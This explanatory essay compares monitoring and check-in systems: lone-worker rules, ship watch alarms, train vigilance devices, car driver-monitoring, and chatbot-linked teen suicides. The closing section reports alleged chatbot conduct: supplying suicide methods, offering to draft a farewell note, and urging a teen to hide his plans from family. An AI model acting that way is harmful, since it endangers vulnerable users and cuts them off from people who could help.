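The designer of a check-in has to decide five things: who asks, how often, what counts as an answer, who finds out if there is no answer, and what that person must then do. Getting one of them wrong can make the rest useless. For example, a manager may phone a night clerk every hour, but the calls don't protect the clerk if the manager assumes an unanswered call means the shop is busy. Some chatbots display break reminders, but their designers have decided only who asks and how often.

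### Gas stations in British Columbia

In March 2005, Grant De Patie, 24, was working alone late at night at a gas station in Maple Ridge, British Columbia. A young man in a stolen vehicle tried to drive off without paying for $12 of fuel. De Patie ran outside to write down the licence plate, as his employer had told him to, according to the Labour Heritage Centre's *Grant's Law* (2019). The vehicle hit him and dragged him to his death.

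The province's workplace-safety agency, WorkSafeBC, held hearings, and its new rules took effect on 1 February 2008. They required drivers to pay before pumping and late-night clerks to have either a protective barrier or a colleague working with them.

The check-in rules also became broader. Employers once had to check on lone workers only where the job carried a risk of disabling injury, but since 2008 they have had to check on anyone they assign to work where help would not be readily available. WorkSafeBC's *Searchable OHS Regulation & related materials* requires the employer to write a procedure that states the interval between checks and what to do if the worker can't be reached, including how to arrange a rescue. A named person must make each check and record the result. There must also be a check at the end of the shift, since a worker who had fallen in a back room might otherwise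 lie there until morning.

The regulation leaves the interval between checks to the employer, who sets it after consulting the worker and any safety committee. Riskier work needs more frequent checks. In its guidelines, WorkSafeBC prefers that somebody see the worker or, failing that, speak to them. If neither is practicable, the worker can send an "OK" signal by phone or from a wearable device. Some devices also raise an alarm when the wearer stops moving. If a signal doesn't arrive, the monitoring company tries to contact the worker and sends emergency help if it can't reach them. A plain panic button gives less protection because an unconscious worker can't press it.

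The guidelines add that a check-in system alone is unlikely to count as readily available help, so a clerk whose manager phones every hour is probably still working alone, legally. This is sensible, because a check-in doesn't prevent an accident and only shortens the time before somebody finds out about it. An hourly phone call would not have saved De Patie, but prepayment might have, because he would have had no reason to run outside.

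Prepayment seems to have worked. The Government of British Columbia's *Grant's Law* reports that fuel thefts of this kind in Vancouver fell from 161 in 2007 to zero in 2012. That is good evidence about prepayment, but it doesn't show whether check-ins work. There seems to be no published evaluation of whether the province's check-ins have reduced deaths or injuries.

Retailers complained that the rules for late-night clerks were impractical, and from April 2012 WorkSafeBC gave them a third option. A clerk can now work alone without a barrier if the employer runs a violence prevention programme. The shop must have video surveillance, good visibility, limited access, and a time-lock safe that nobody can open during the night. The clerk must be at least 19 and wear a monitored emergency transmitter. An independent auditor must confirm this after the first year and every two years after that.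 The late-night rules now start at 11 p.m., an hour later than in the version WorkSafeBC's board first approved, as described in CSP Daily News' *Grant's Law Approved*.

The change outraged De Patie's family, according to the Salmon Arm Observer's *Family outraged by relaxation of rules for late night workers*. WorkSafeBC's spokeswoman, Roberta Ellis, told The Safety Mag that it did not weaken the rules and that the agency also had to let businesses operate. In 2016 De Patie's father, Doug, was still asking for the change to be reversed, Global News reported in *B.C. rally held for gas station workers' safety*.

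Ellis had a point, because the duty to check on lone workers stayed in force and a locked safe makes a robbery less worthwhile. But a barrier is built in and works even if an attack surprises the clerk. The transmitter presumably helps only if the clerk has time to use it, and then only once somebody arrives.

### Officers asleep on the bridge

Early on 29 June 2003, the chief officer of the cargo ship Jambo was alone on the bridge off north-west Scotland. The seaman who shared his watch had left at 3:55 a.m. to do his rounds and have a smoke. The officer had been working 12 hours a day for at least ten days, and by 4:15 he was asleep. An hour later the ship hit a reef. All seven crew members survived, but the ship sank with 3,300 tons of zinc concentrate on board, according to Professional Mariner's *Sinking off Scotland leads to questions about watch system*.

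Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) attributed more than six groundings a year in UK waters to absent or incapacitated watchkeepers, and called for compulsory alarms on ships that sail with one person on watch. The MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio* (2014) summarises the branch's 2004 study of accidents it had investigated between 1994 and 2003. Of 23 ships that ran aground, nine did so between midnight and 6 a.m. with fatigue as a contributing factor. In eight of those nine, a lone officer had fallen asleep with the autopilot on and no watch alarm in use.

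The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, had already adopted a technical standard for such an alarm in May 2002, but only as a recommendation. It made the alarms compulsory in June 2009 and phased them in by size of ship. Under *Resolution MSC.282(86)*, existing cargo ships between 500 and 3,000 tons, the class that included Jambo, had until their first survey after 1 July 2013 to fit one. The alarm must be on whenever the ship is under way at sea.

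IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) describes how the alarm works. It stays silent for a set period of between 3 and 12 minutes, and then a light flashes on the bridge. If the officer does not respond within 15 seconds, a buzzer sounds there. After another 15 seconds an alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is, loud enough to wake them. If there is still no response after another 90 seconds, it sounds for other crew members who could take over. (On larger ships this last delay can be as long as three minutes, to give the master time to reach the bridge.)

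A single action, such as pressing a button, stops the sequence and starts a new silent period. The officer can do this only from a place with a proper view out, not from a cabin. Holding the button down does not prolong the silence. Because the alarms come in stages, an officer who is merely busy has 30 seconds to respond before the alarm disturbs anyone else.

An alarm that sounds only on a ship's bridge may be no use if the officer there is asleep or drunk. In July 2021 the watch officer of the cargo ship BBC Marmara, who had probably been drinking, missed a turn off the west coast of Scotland. The chart system's alarm rang 15 times before anybody corrected the course, according to The Maritime Executive's *Watch Officer Was Sleeping and Likely Drunk as Cargo Ship Grounds*, and the ship later ran aground. The MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) lists the removal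 of safeguards, including the lookout and the watch alarm, among the safety issues.

In October 2024 the master of the Kairit came to the bridge at 6:50 a.m. and found alarms ringing and the chief officer asleep. The ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish coast. As on Jambo, the officer had fallen asleep after a seaman left the bridge on a routine round. The watch alarm, which should have woken the master, was off, according to the *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025) by MSIU, Malta's marine accident investigators.

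### Alarms switched off and alarms that stayed silent

The ship Danio ran onto the Farne Islands, off north-east England, at 3:30 a.m. on 16 March 2013. Its chief officer had started his watch at 11 p.m. and was probably asleep by midnight. The night was clear, and an alert officer could have seen the islands' lighthouse for almost three hours before the ship struck. The ship had a working watch alarm, although the rules did not yet require one. Even at its longest setting, the alarm would have alerted the master about 13 minutes after the officer's last response. But the crew always kept it switched off, with the key left in the control panel. Neither the master nor the chief officer could remember anyone ever using it.

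The company's risk assessment listed the ship's alarm as a safeguard, and an internal audit three weeks before the accident had found nothing wrong. The crew falsified their records of working hours. On some other ships, the crews could not use the alarm. According to the MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Jackie Moon*, neither the master nor the chief officer knew how to operate theirs. The MAIB's *Report on the investigation into the grounding of Lerrix* says the alarm was out of order and concludes that a working one could probably have prevented the accident.

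It is hard to say how often crews switch their alarms off. The MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) counts 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and similar accidents since June 2009. In 20 of them, the officer was the only lookout at night or in poor visibility, the alarm was disabled, or both. The MAIB does not give a separate figure for disabled alarms.

Japan has better numbers. The Japan Transport Safety Board's digest *For Prevention of Accidents Caused by Dozing Watchkeepers* (2023) covers 45 accidents, from reports the board published between 2018 and 2022, in which someone dozed off while in charge of a cargo ship or tanker. Forty of the ships had a watch alarm. The alarm was off on six of them (15%) and, more surprisingly, failed to sound on 33 of the other 34.

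On 16 of the 33 ships, a motion sensor had probably registered the dozing officer's movements as normal activity. Nine ships probably had their accidents before the silent period ran out, and one of these two explanations applied to three more. Two ships had a covered sensor and two had faulty wiring. The board could not explain the remaining case.

The board studied only accidents, so the alarm's failure in 33 of 34 cases doesn't show how often it fails overall. If an alarm woke an officer in time, there was no accident to investigate. Judging how well the alarms work also requires knowing what share of ships keep them on. In the Japanese accidents, 34 ships had the alarm on and 6 had it off, a ratio of about 5.7 to 1. If 95% of similar ships keep it on, the ratio in the whole fleet is 19 to 1, and ships with the alarm on have these accidents at only 30% of the rate of the others (5.7 ÷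 19). If 85% keep it on, the fleet ratio is also about 5.7 to 1, and the alarm makes no difference. Nobody seems to have measured this share. Even if somebody did, the comparison could make the alarm look more effective than it is, because crews who switch it off may also be careless in other ways.

The causes of failure are more useful than the rate because they expose a conflict in the design. The MAIB found that crews considered the alarm an unnecessary nuisance. It partly blamed older, standalone systems that the officer has to reset by pressing something, and contrasted them with systems that reset when a sensor detects movement or when the officer uses the bridge equipment. A motion sensor bothers the crew less, but someone asleep in a chair still moves and could reset the alarm. Of the 45 Japanese watchkeepers, 29 were sitting in a chair. Resetting the alarm when the officer adjusts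 the radar or changes course seems a better compromise, since a sleeping officer is unlikely to do either. But on a quiet night with the autopilot on, an alert officer may not do either for a long time, so the alarm would still need a button.

An alarm also doesn't address why officers are so tired. On Jambo and Danio, two officers alternated six-hour watches and did other work in port, a pattern the MAIB considers unsafe. Britain proposed that ships like these carry two watchkeeping officers as well as the master, but too few other countries supported this. An alarm costs far less than another officer, which may be why that measure passed instead.

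### A pedal that accepted the wrong answer

On 31 January 2003, the driver of a commuter train had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney. The train had a dead man's pedal, which was supposed to apply the brakes if he stopped pressing it. After he collapsed, the weight of his legs kept it down. The train entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and overturned, killing him and six passengers. A guard on board could have applied an emergency brake but did not.

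The pedal monitored the driver continuously, whereas phone calls and bridge alarms check only at intervals. But it measured only pressure, so the weight of an unconscious driver's legs could hold it down. The IMO's standard for ships, adopted the year before, avoids this fault because holding down a button does not extend the silent period.

A vigilance device on a train also works without anyone else having to notice that the driver has stopped responding or decide what to do about it. The driver must take a new action at short intervals, such as pressing a button or, on many trains, using the controls. If the driver does nothing, a light comes on, then a buzzer sounds, and then the train brakes. This is possible because a train can usually stop safely where it is. A ship can't stop so quickly, and a clerk lying injured in a shop needs another person to come.

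The device should catch a train driver who has lost consciousness, but it is less reliable with a drowsy one. A driver who responds once a minute presses the button 420 times in a seven-hour shift, nearly always while wide awake. After months of this, pressing it when the light comes on takes no thought, and the driver may keep doing it while half asleep. These habitual presses are hard to measure because the train's recorder logs the same press whether or not the driver was paying attention. There also seems to be no published comparison of accident rates on similar trains with and without the devices.

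Varying the task, such as by asking the driver to press one of several buttons, would make a reflexive response less likely to be correct. But it would also take the driver's attention off the track hundreds of times a shift. Cars that partly drive themselves pose a similar problem.

The three systems compare as follows.

| | Lone workers in British Columbia | Ship's bridge alarm | Train vigilance device |
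|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A named person, sometimes through a device | A timer | A timer |
| How often | The employer decides, according to risk | Every 3 to 12 minutes | Typically every minute or so |
| What counts as an answer | Being seen, speaking, or sending a signal | Pressing a button, using equipment or, on some ships, moving | Pressing a button or using the controls |
| Who learns of silence | The named person or a monitoring company | The officer, then the master, then other crew | The driver, then the braking system |
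| What happens next | Attempts at contact, then rescue | Somebody goes to the bridge | The train stops |

### How often to ask

If checks are evenly spaced and trouble is equally likely to start at any moment, it starts on average halfway between two checks. Help then arrives after the response time plus half the interval on average, and the whole interval at most.

Suppose a ship's alarm has a silent period of 12 minutes, then takes half a minute to call the master, who needs, say, two minutes to reach the bridge. The average delay is 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 minutes, and the longest is 14.5. At 8 knots, the speed at which Danio hit the rocks, the ship would travel 1.1 nautical miles in the average case and 1.9 in the worst. With a silent period of 3 minutes, the average delay is 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 minutes, or about half a nautical mile. Checking four times as often only about halves the average delay,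 because calling the master and waiting for them to arrive still takes 2.5 minutes.

The burden of extra checks grows faster. A six-hour watch has 30 silent periods of 12 minutes but 120 of 3 minutes. If an alert officer fails to respond in time to one prompt in 1,000 and stands two watches a day, the 12-minute setting will wake the master needlessly about every 17 days, and the 3-minute setting about every four. An exhausted master who has the key may then turn the alarm off, which removes any limit on the delay.

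False alarms are a bigger problem when real emergencies are very rare. If a lone worker has one disabling accident in 2,000 eight-hour shifts (about nine years' work), hourly checks would mean 16,000 checks for one emergency. If the worker misses 1% of them for harmless reasons, such as a flat battery or a trip to the toilet, the person in charge will get 160 false alarms for every real one. Checking every 15 minutes would cut the average wait for the next check from 30 minutes to 7.5 but raise the number of false alarms to 640. This is a good reason to try to reach the worker before calling an ambulance, as WorkSafeBC's guidelines describe. The person in charge also has to keep taking alarms seriously after many false ones.

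Habitual answering can cancel out the benefit of frequent checks. Suppose that officers prompted every 12 minutes never answer in their sleep, so their average delay stays at 8.5 minutes. Officers prompted every 3 minutes are more practised, and answer a proportion q of prompts while dozing. On average they answer q/(1 − q) prompts before they miss one, and each adds 3 minutes to the delay. If q is 60%, they answer 1.5 prompts, which adds 4.5 minutes and raises the delay to 8.5 minutes, the same as with the 12-minute alarm. If q is 80%, the delay is 16 minutes, nearly twice as long. The true proportions are unknown, and the effect at sea may be small, because even a ship's officer prompted every 3 minutes gets far fewer prompts than a train driver.

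Some emergencies happen too fast for check-ins at any practical interval to help. A child caught in a blind cord can die in two or three minutes, so even a parent who checked every five minutes would often be too late. Check-ins work best when trouble develops slowly, as when a ship drifts off course, or when an injured person can survive for a while, as with a broken leg.

JTSB advises crews to set the silent period as short as possible and to check the angle of the motion sensor. A draft of the technical standard, IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), still includes settings of 3, 6 and 12 minutes. A shorter setting might have helped the nine Japanese ships that had accidents during the silent period, at least four of which may have had it set to more than ten minutes. It probably would not have helped the 16 ships on which the sensor registered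 a sleeping officer's movements as activity, because each movement would have restarted the silent period.

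## Attention checks in partly automated cars

A partly automated car controls its own speed and steering on some roads, but the driver has to keep watching and take over when the system fails. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, keeps a distance from the car in front and follows the lane markings. Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD) also obeys traffic lights and changes lanes, but the driver still has to supervise it. Carmakers therefore build in attention checks, like the alarm on a ship's bridge. The checks have to come far more often than on a ship, because a car at 70 mph travels a quarter of a mile in 13 seconds.

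### Why drivers stop watching

People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens, and a driver's own experience suggests that watching is unnecessary. Suppose a system would crash once every 50,000 miles if nobody supervised it, about ten times as often as Americans have crashes that the police record. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year with the system on would still have a 77% chance of not having to prevent a crash in the first year (e^−0.26 ≈ 0.77). By the rule of three, a year without one rules out only failure rates above about one per 4,300 miles.

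Drivers have more reason to relax when the system improves. A Tesla owner who sleeps at the wheel told NBC News, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away" (quoted in Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

Some of the gaps are deliberate. Above 65 mph, the cruise control on Ford's Mustang Mach-E does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason is dangerous too. But the driver then has to spot a stopped car at high speed. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, the owner's manual does not mention this particular limit.

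### Checking hands and checking eyes

The older attention check measures torque, the twisting force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. In one mode of Ford's system, a warning appears after 15 seconds without torque. The sensor is cheap, but it doesn't detect where the driver is looking. Someone reading a phone with one hand on the wheel passes the check, and an attentive driver with a light grip may get a warning. Some owners have hung weights on the wheel to supply the torque, just as the unconscious train driver's legs held down the pedal near Waterfall.

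A camera pointed at the driver's face checks attention more directly. Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain highways, gives a first alert when the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds. If the driver keeps looking away, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to a crawl or a stop. But the five-second timer restarts whenever the camera detects a forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds, so a driver could look elsewhere 96% of the time without getting an alert.

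On 24 February 2024 in San Antonio, a Ford Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at almost 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In the five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked mostly at the navigation screen and glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The system gave no alert and classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

Eight days later another Mach-E killed two people in Philadelphia. The driver had been drinking and was doing 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB thinks she was probably using her phone. The camera recorded her as looking through the windshield just before the crash, but it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. It also could not detect drowsiness. Ford had a separate feature for that, but it relied on detecting erratic steering, so it worked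 only when the driver was steering.

Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers and said it would take the NTSB's recommendations "under serious consideration", according to Shepardson. But attention checks are especially important for drivers who have been drinking.

Tesla owners have used sunglasses, photographs of themselves and, as InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* reports, doll heads to fool their cars' cameras. No carmaker can stop everyone who is determined to cheat, but the San Antonio crash is more worrying because that driver apparently got past the check without trying to.

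### Autopilot's record

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla hit a truck crossing the highway. Neither he nor the car, which was on Autopilot, braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in all. In 2017 the NTSB concluded that steering torque was a poor measure of attention and recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers find a better one. After a fatal crash in 2018, it criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement", according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*.

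The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can seek recalls, opened an investigation in August 2021. By then, Teslas on Autopilot had been in 11 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 17 people and killed one, according to autoevolution. Where footage existed, the emergency vehicles had been visible for eight seconds on average. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reported early data showing that drivers in 11 crashes had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action. Four of the 11 cars had given no attention warning.

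The agency eventually examined 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), 211 of the remaining 467 were collisions with something in the car's path that an attentive driver could have avoided or made less severe. In another 145, the car slid off a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automated steering. The agency identified 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which misuse apparently played a role.

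For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. At 70 mph, a car covers about 510 feet in five seconds, and an alert driver can usually stop in about 390 feet on a dry road. Yet in 82% of the incidents with usable data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) adds that these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for attention.

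The crashes show that a driver could satisfy the check without watching the road. As with the Japanese ships, though, a sample of crashes can't show how often the warnings worked. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check with a system that could do so much.

### A recall that reached almost every car

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. The fix was a software update, so owners did not have to return anything. It made the warnings larger on some models, and the checks stricter just after a driver turned on Autopilot and near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the alerts would lose Autopilot for a week. By January 2026 Tesla had fixed 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

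The update reached many cars, but its changes were less impressive. It added an optional setting that switched off the whole system when the driver turned the wheel, so that the car slowed noticeably and the driver realised the automated steering was off. But on cars already on the road, this setting was off by default. Koopman, a critic of the recall, said in Fortune (2024) that NHTSA was in effect asking Tesla how a fix that stayed switched off could count as a fix. The agency's testers also covered the cabin camera and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

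In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in updated cars. The recall was less than five months old, so that is four or five a month, compared with about 17 a month in the last year of the earlier analysis. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the later count was preliminary and excluded cars without the update. It is impossible to say whether the fix helped without knowing how far people drove on Autopilot in each period. The agency does not seem to have announced a conclusion.

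### How drivers adapt

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published a study of this problem in 2024. Fourteen people each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received more than 3,800 attention warnings, about one every three miles. On average they responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. Over the month, fewer warnings reached the more urgent stages.

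The drivers had learned which responses would satisfy the car's attention checks and how to fit other activities between warnings, much as train drivers come to press the vigilance button out of habit. Fourteen people are too few to show how common this is, and the study can't show whether it caused crashes. But the drivers' behavior is a reason not to treat a quick response to a warning as proof of attention.

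The IIHS also rates the safeguards. To earn its top rating, a system must monitor the driver's eyes and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, and not operate if the driver has unfastened the seat belt or turned off automatic braking. In its first ratings, in March 2024, the IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, including Autopilot, FSD and BlueCruise. Two were marginal, one from Lexus was acceptable, and none was good. These ratings measure design rather than crashes, but they give carmakers a reason to improve their safeguards before a rule requires it.

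The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB recommended in 2026 that NHTSA require effective monitoring in new partly automated cars. The European Union has required a distraction warning in new models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether or not they are automated. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn the driver after about 3.5 seconds of looking away, typically down at a phone or screen.

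That is stricter than Ford's five seconds, but it might not have helped in San Antonio. None of the driver's glances at the screen lasted more than 1.6 seconds, so only a system that added them up would have detected that he was hardly watching the road. The NTSB asked Ford to build such a system.

### Looser checks and sleeping drivers

Tesla has meanwhile relaxed some of its checks. In early 2023 Elon Musk, its chief executive, agreed with a suggestion that drivers with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience should no longer get reminders to hold the wheel, according to *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023). In 2024 Tesla began letting FSD drivers keep their hands off the wheel as long as the camera showed them watching the road. In late 2025 Musk said that the newest version would let drivers text, depending on the traffic, although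 most states ban texting while driving.

Replacing the wheel reminder with a camera was reasonable because the reminder bothered attentive drivers and missed inattentive ones. Exempting experienced drivers is harder to defend because they are the most likely to have stopped watching the road. Letting drivers text abandons the attention check, at least in light traffic.

By September 2026 NBC News had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. The videos suggest that the driver-monitoring camera sometimes fails, though some may be staged, and 43 videos can't show how common sleeping is among the drivers of millions of Teslas. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, asked the transportation secretary whether NHTSA had tested the camera with sunglasses, hats or a covered lens, according to Claims Journal's *House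 Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He also objected to a message that encouraged drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". This could be good advice if the system drives better than a drowsy person, but it also gives that person a reason not to stop and rest.

Older drivers present a similar difficulty because those who most need self-driving may be the least able to supervise it, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. Musk, however, said in November 2026 that self-driving made travel safer for older drivers.

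European regulators have been more cautious. The Dutch authority approved FSD in April 2026 after 18 months of work, and drivers there must pass a quiz before they can turn it on. By September, five other EU countries had accepted the Dutch certificate. Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

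### What companies must report

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automation. For partly automated cars, the duty applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and at least one of the following is true:

- someone died
- someone went to hospital
- the crash involved a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle had to be towed away

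Companies originally had to report a crash within one day of learning of it if it met any of the first three conditions, and within five days otherwise. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days.

The order avoids two weaknesses of section 15(b), under which Fisher-Price reported sleeper deaths. The company does not have to judge whether its product might be dangerous, and NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. But a company can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum. That delay matters much more than a four-day difference in the deadline.

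Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, but mostly when an airbag or similar device has deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-recorded crashes. A damaged antenna or a poor signal can also block the data. Even so, Tesla probably detects more of its crashes than companies that wait for customers to complain, which makes its record look worse than theirs.

The order does not require companies to report how many miles people drive with the systems on. Suppose one company's cars have 500 crashes in 5 billion miles and another's have 20 in 100 million. The first company has 25 times as many crashes but half the crash rate, and the published data would show only the crash counts. NHTSA says it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The order can do this without mileage, because a cluster of cars hitting parked fire engines is worth investigating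 whatever the overall crash rate.

First reports can also be wrong about the cause. In June 2026 a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

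### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla says that its systems require a fully attentive driver, who remains responsible for the car, and that people who use them crash less. Its finance chief has reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk has shown a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". But according to PBS, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible in August 2025 for a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019 and awarded more than $240 million, and Tesla said it would appeal.

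The main objection to the figures is that they count Tesla's crashes and other cars' crashes by different standards. Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, drawing on a Reuters investigation, wrote in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed but counted other cars' crashes whenever a vehicle was towed away. If towing is twice as common as airbag deployment, a Tesla that crashed as often as other cars would seem to crash half as often, and the 85% reduction would really be 70%.

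Tesla also compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. It counted a crash against FSD only if the system had been on within five seconds of the crash, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. Tesla would therefore not count a crash against FSD if the driver had taken control six seconds earlier to correct the car's mistake.

FSD may well be safer than ordinary driving, and none of this shows that it is more dangerous. But Tesla's figures are for a car and a supervising driver together, so even a fair comparison would not show that the driver can safely sleep or text. Estimating how much the supervision contributes would require crash rates for attentive and inattentive drivers on similar roads.

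Some of the missing data exist. In its 2024 letter about the recall, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each month with Autopilot on and off, and how many warnings they had displayed. The senators want the agency to make every company disclose its mileage routinely.

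## Deaths linked to AI chatbots and how they came to light

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, for ten months. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, seven months after he began using OpenAI's ChatGPT regularly for homework. Both families blamed the chatbots and sued. The parents learned what their sons had been discussing only after the boys died, whereas a Tesla that hits a parked fire engine leaves a wreck that others can see.

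### Conversations that nobody else sees

People mostly use chatbots alone, on a phone or laptop, at any hour. A parent glancing in can't easily tell whether a teenager is asking about geometry or writing about suicide. ChatGPT can also save details from one conversation and use them in later ones, so months of conversations can feel like a friendship. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the Raines against OpenAI, alleges that the company turned this memory on by default, and that by March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past 2 a.m.

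Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, point out that a relationship with an AI companion has no natural endpoint, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep it going. Human friends, by contrast, have to sleep, and friendships often end when people move away. The paper cites an estimate that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. It presents its account of the possible harms as speculative hypotheses for others to test.

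### Sewell Setzer

Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, in October 2024. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage of the case. The allegations have not been tested at trial.

Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of these characters. His parents saw him withdraw to his bedroom and quit the basketball team. They took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about the app and thought social media was the cause.

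On 23 February 2024 Sewell's parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to the chatbot character that he could "come home" right then. The character's reply encouraged him to, and he died shortly afterwards. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that Sewell had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and that the company had no means of notifying an adult. A filter that checked only his last message would probably have passed it, because "come home" is harmless in most conversations and its meaning here was clear only from what he had written before.

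### The ruling and the settlement

The defendants were Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. They argued that the chatbot's output was speech that users have a constitutional right to receive, that the app was a service rather than a product, and that they had no legal duty to prevent a suicide.

On 21 May 2025 the court let most of Garcia's claims proceed. American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. In an earlier case, a mother could not bring a product claim over a video game that she said had inspired her son's killer. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when an injured man claimed that its design had distracted a driver. The court in Garcia's case followed the same distinction, allowing product claims over design choices, such as the lack of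 an age check or the characters' human mannerisms, but not over ideas or expressions within the app.

This distinction will be hard to apply to chatbots. If engineers train a model to agree with its users, a dangerously agreeable reply is both expression and the result of a design choice.

The court accepted that the company could invoke its users' free speech rights, but it was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants also objected that Garcia had not said that she usually used parental controls or read software warnings. The court found that she didn't need to, because she had alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. It dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

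The court decided only that Garcia had alleged enough for her case to continue, and it made no finding that the app caused Sewell's death. It also applied Florida law, so its ruling doesn't settle whether the CPSC could regulate a chatbot as an "article".

On 7 January 2026 the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed "in principle" to settle, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Those cases came from Colorado, New York and Texas. Dawn reported that the terms were secret. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to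 JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The settlement spared the families years of litigation, but it meant that no jury would decide what the company knew or whether its design was defective. A jury did decide those questions about Sta-Rite's pool drains.

### Adam Raine

Adam first asked ChatGPT about subjects like geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. In late 2024, according to the Raines' complaint, he began to write about anxiety, loneliness and then suicide. The family alleges that over the next few months ChatGPT supplied information about methods, offered to draft a farewell note and presented itself as the only confidant who understood him. When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to notice his plans and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep them hidden.

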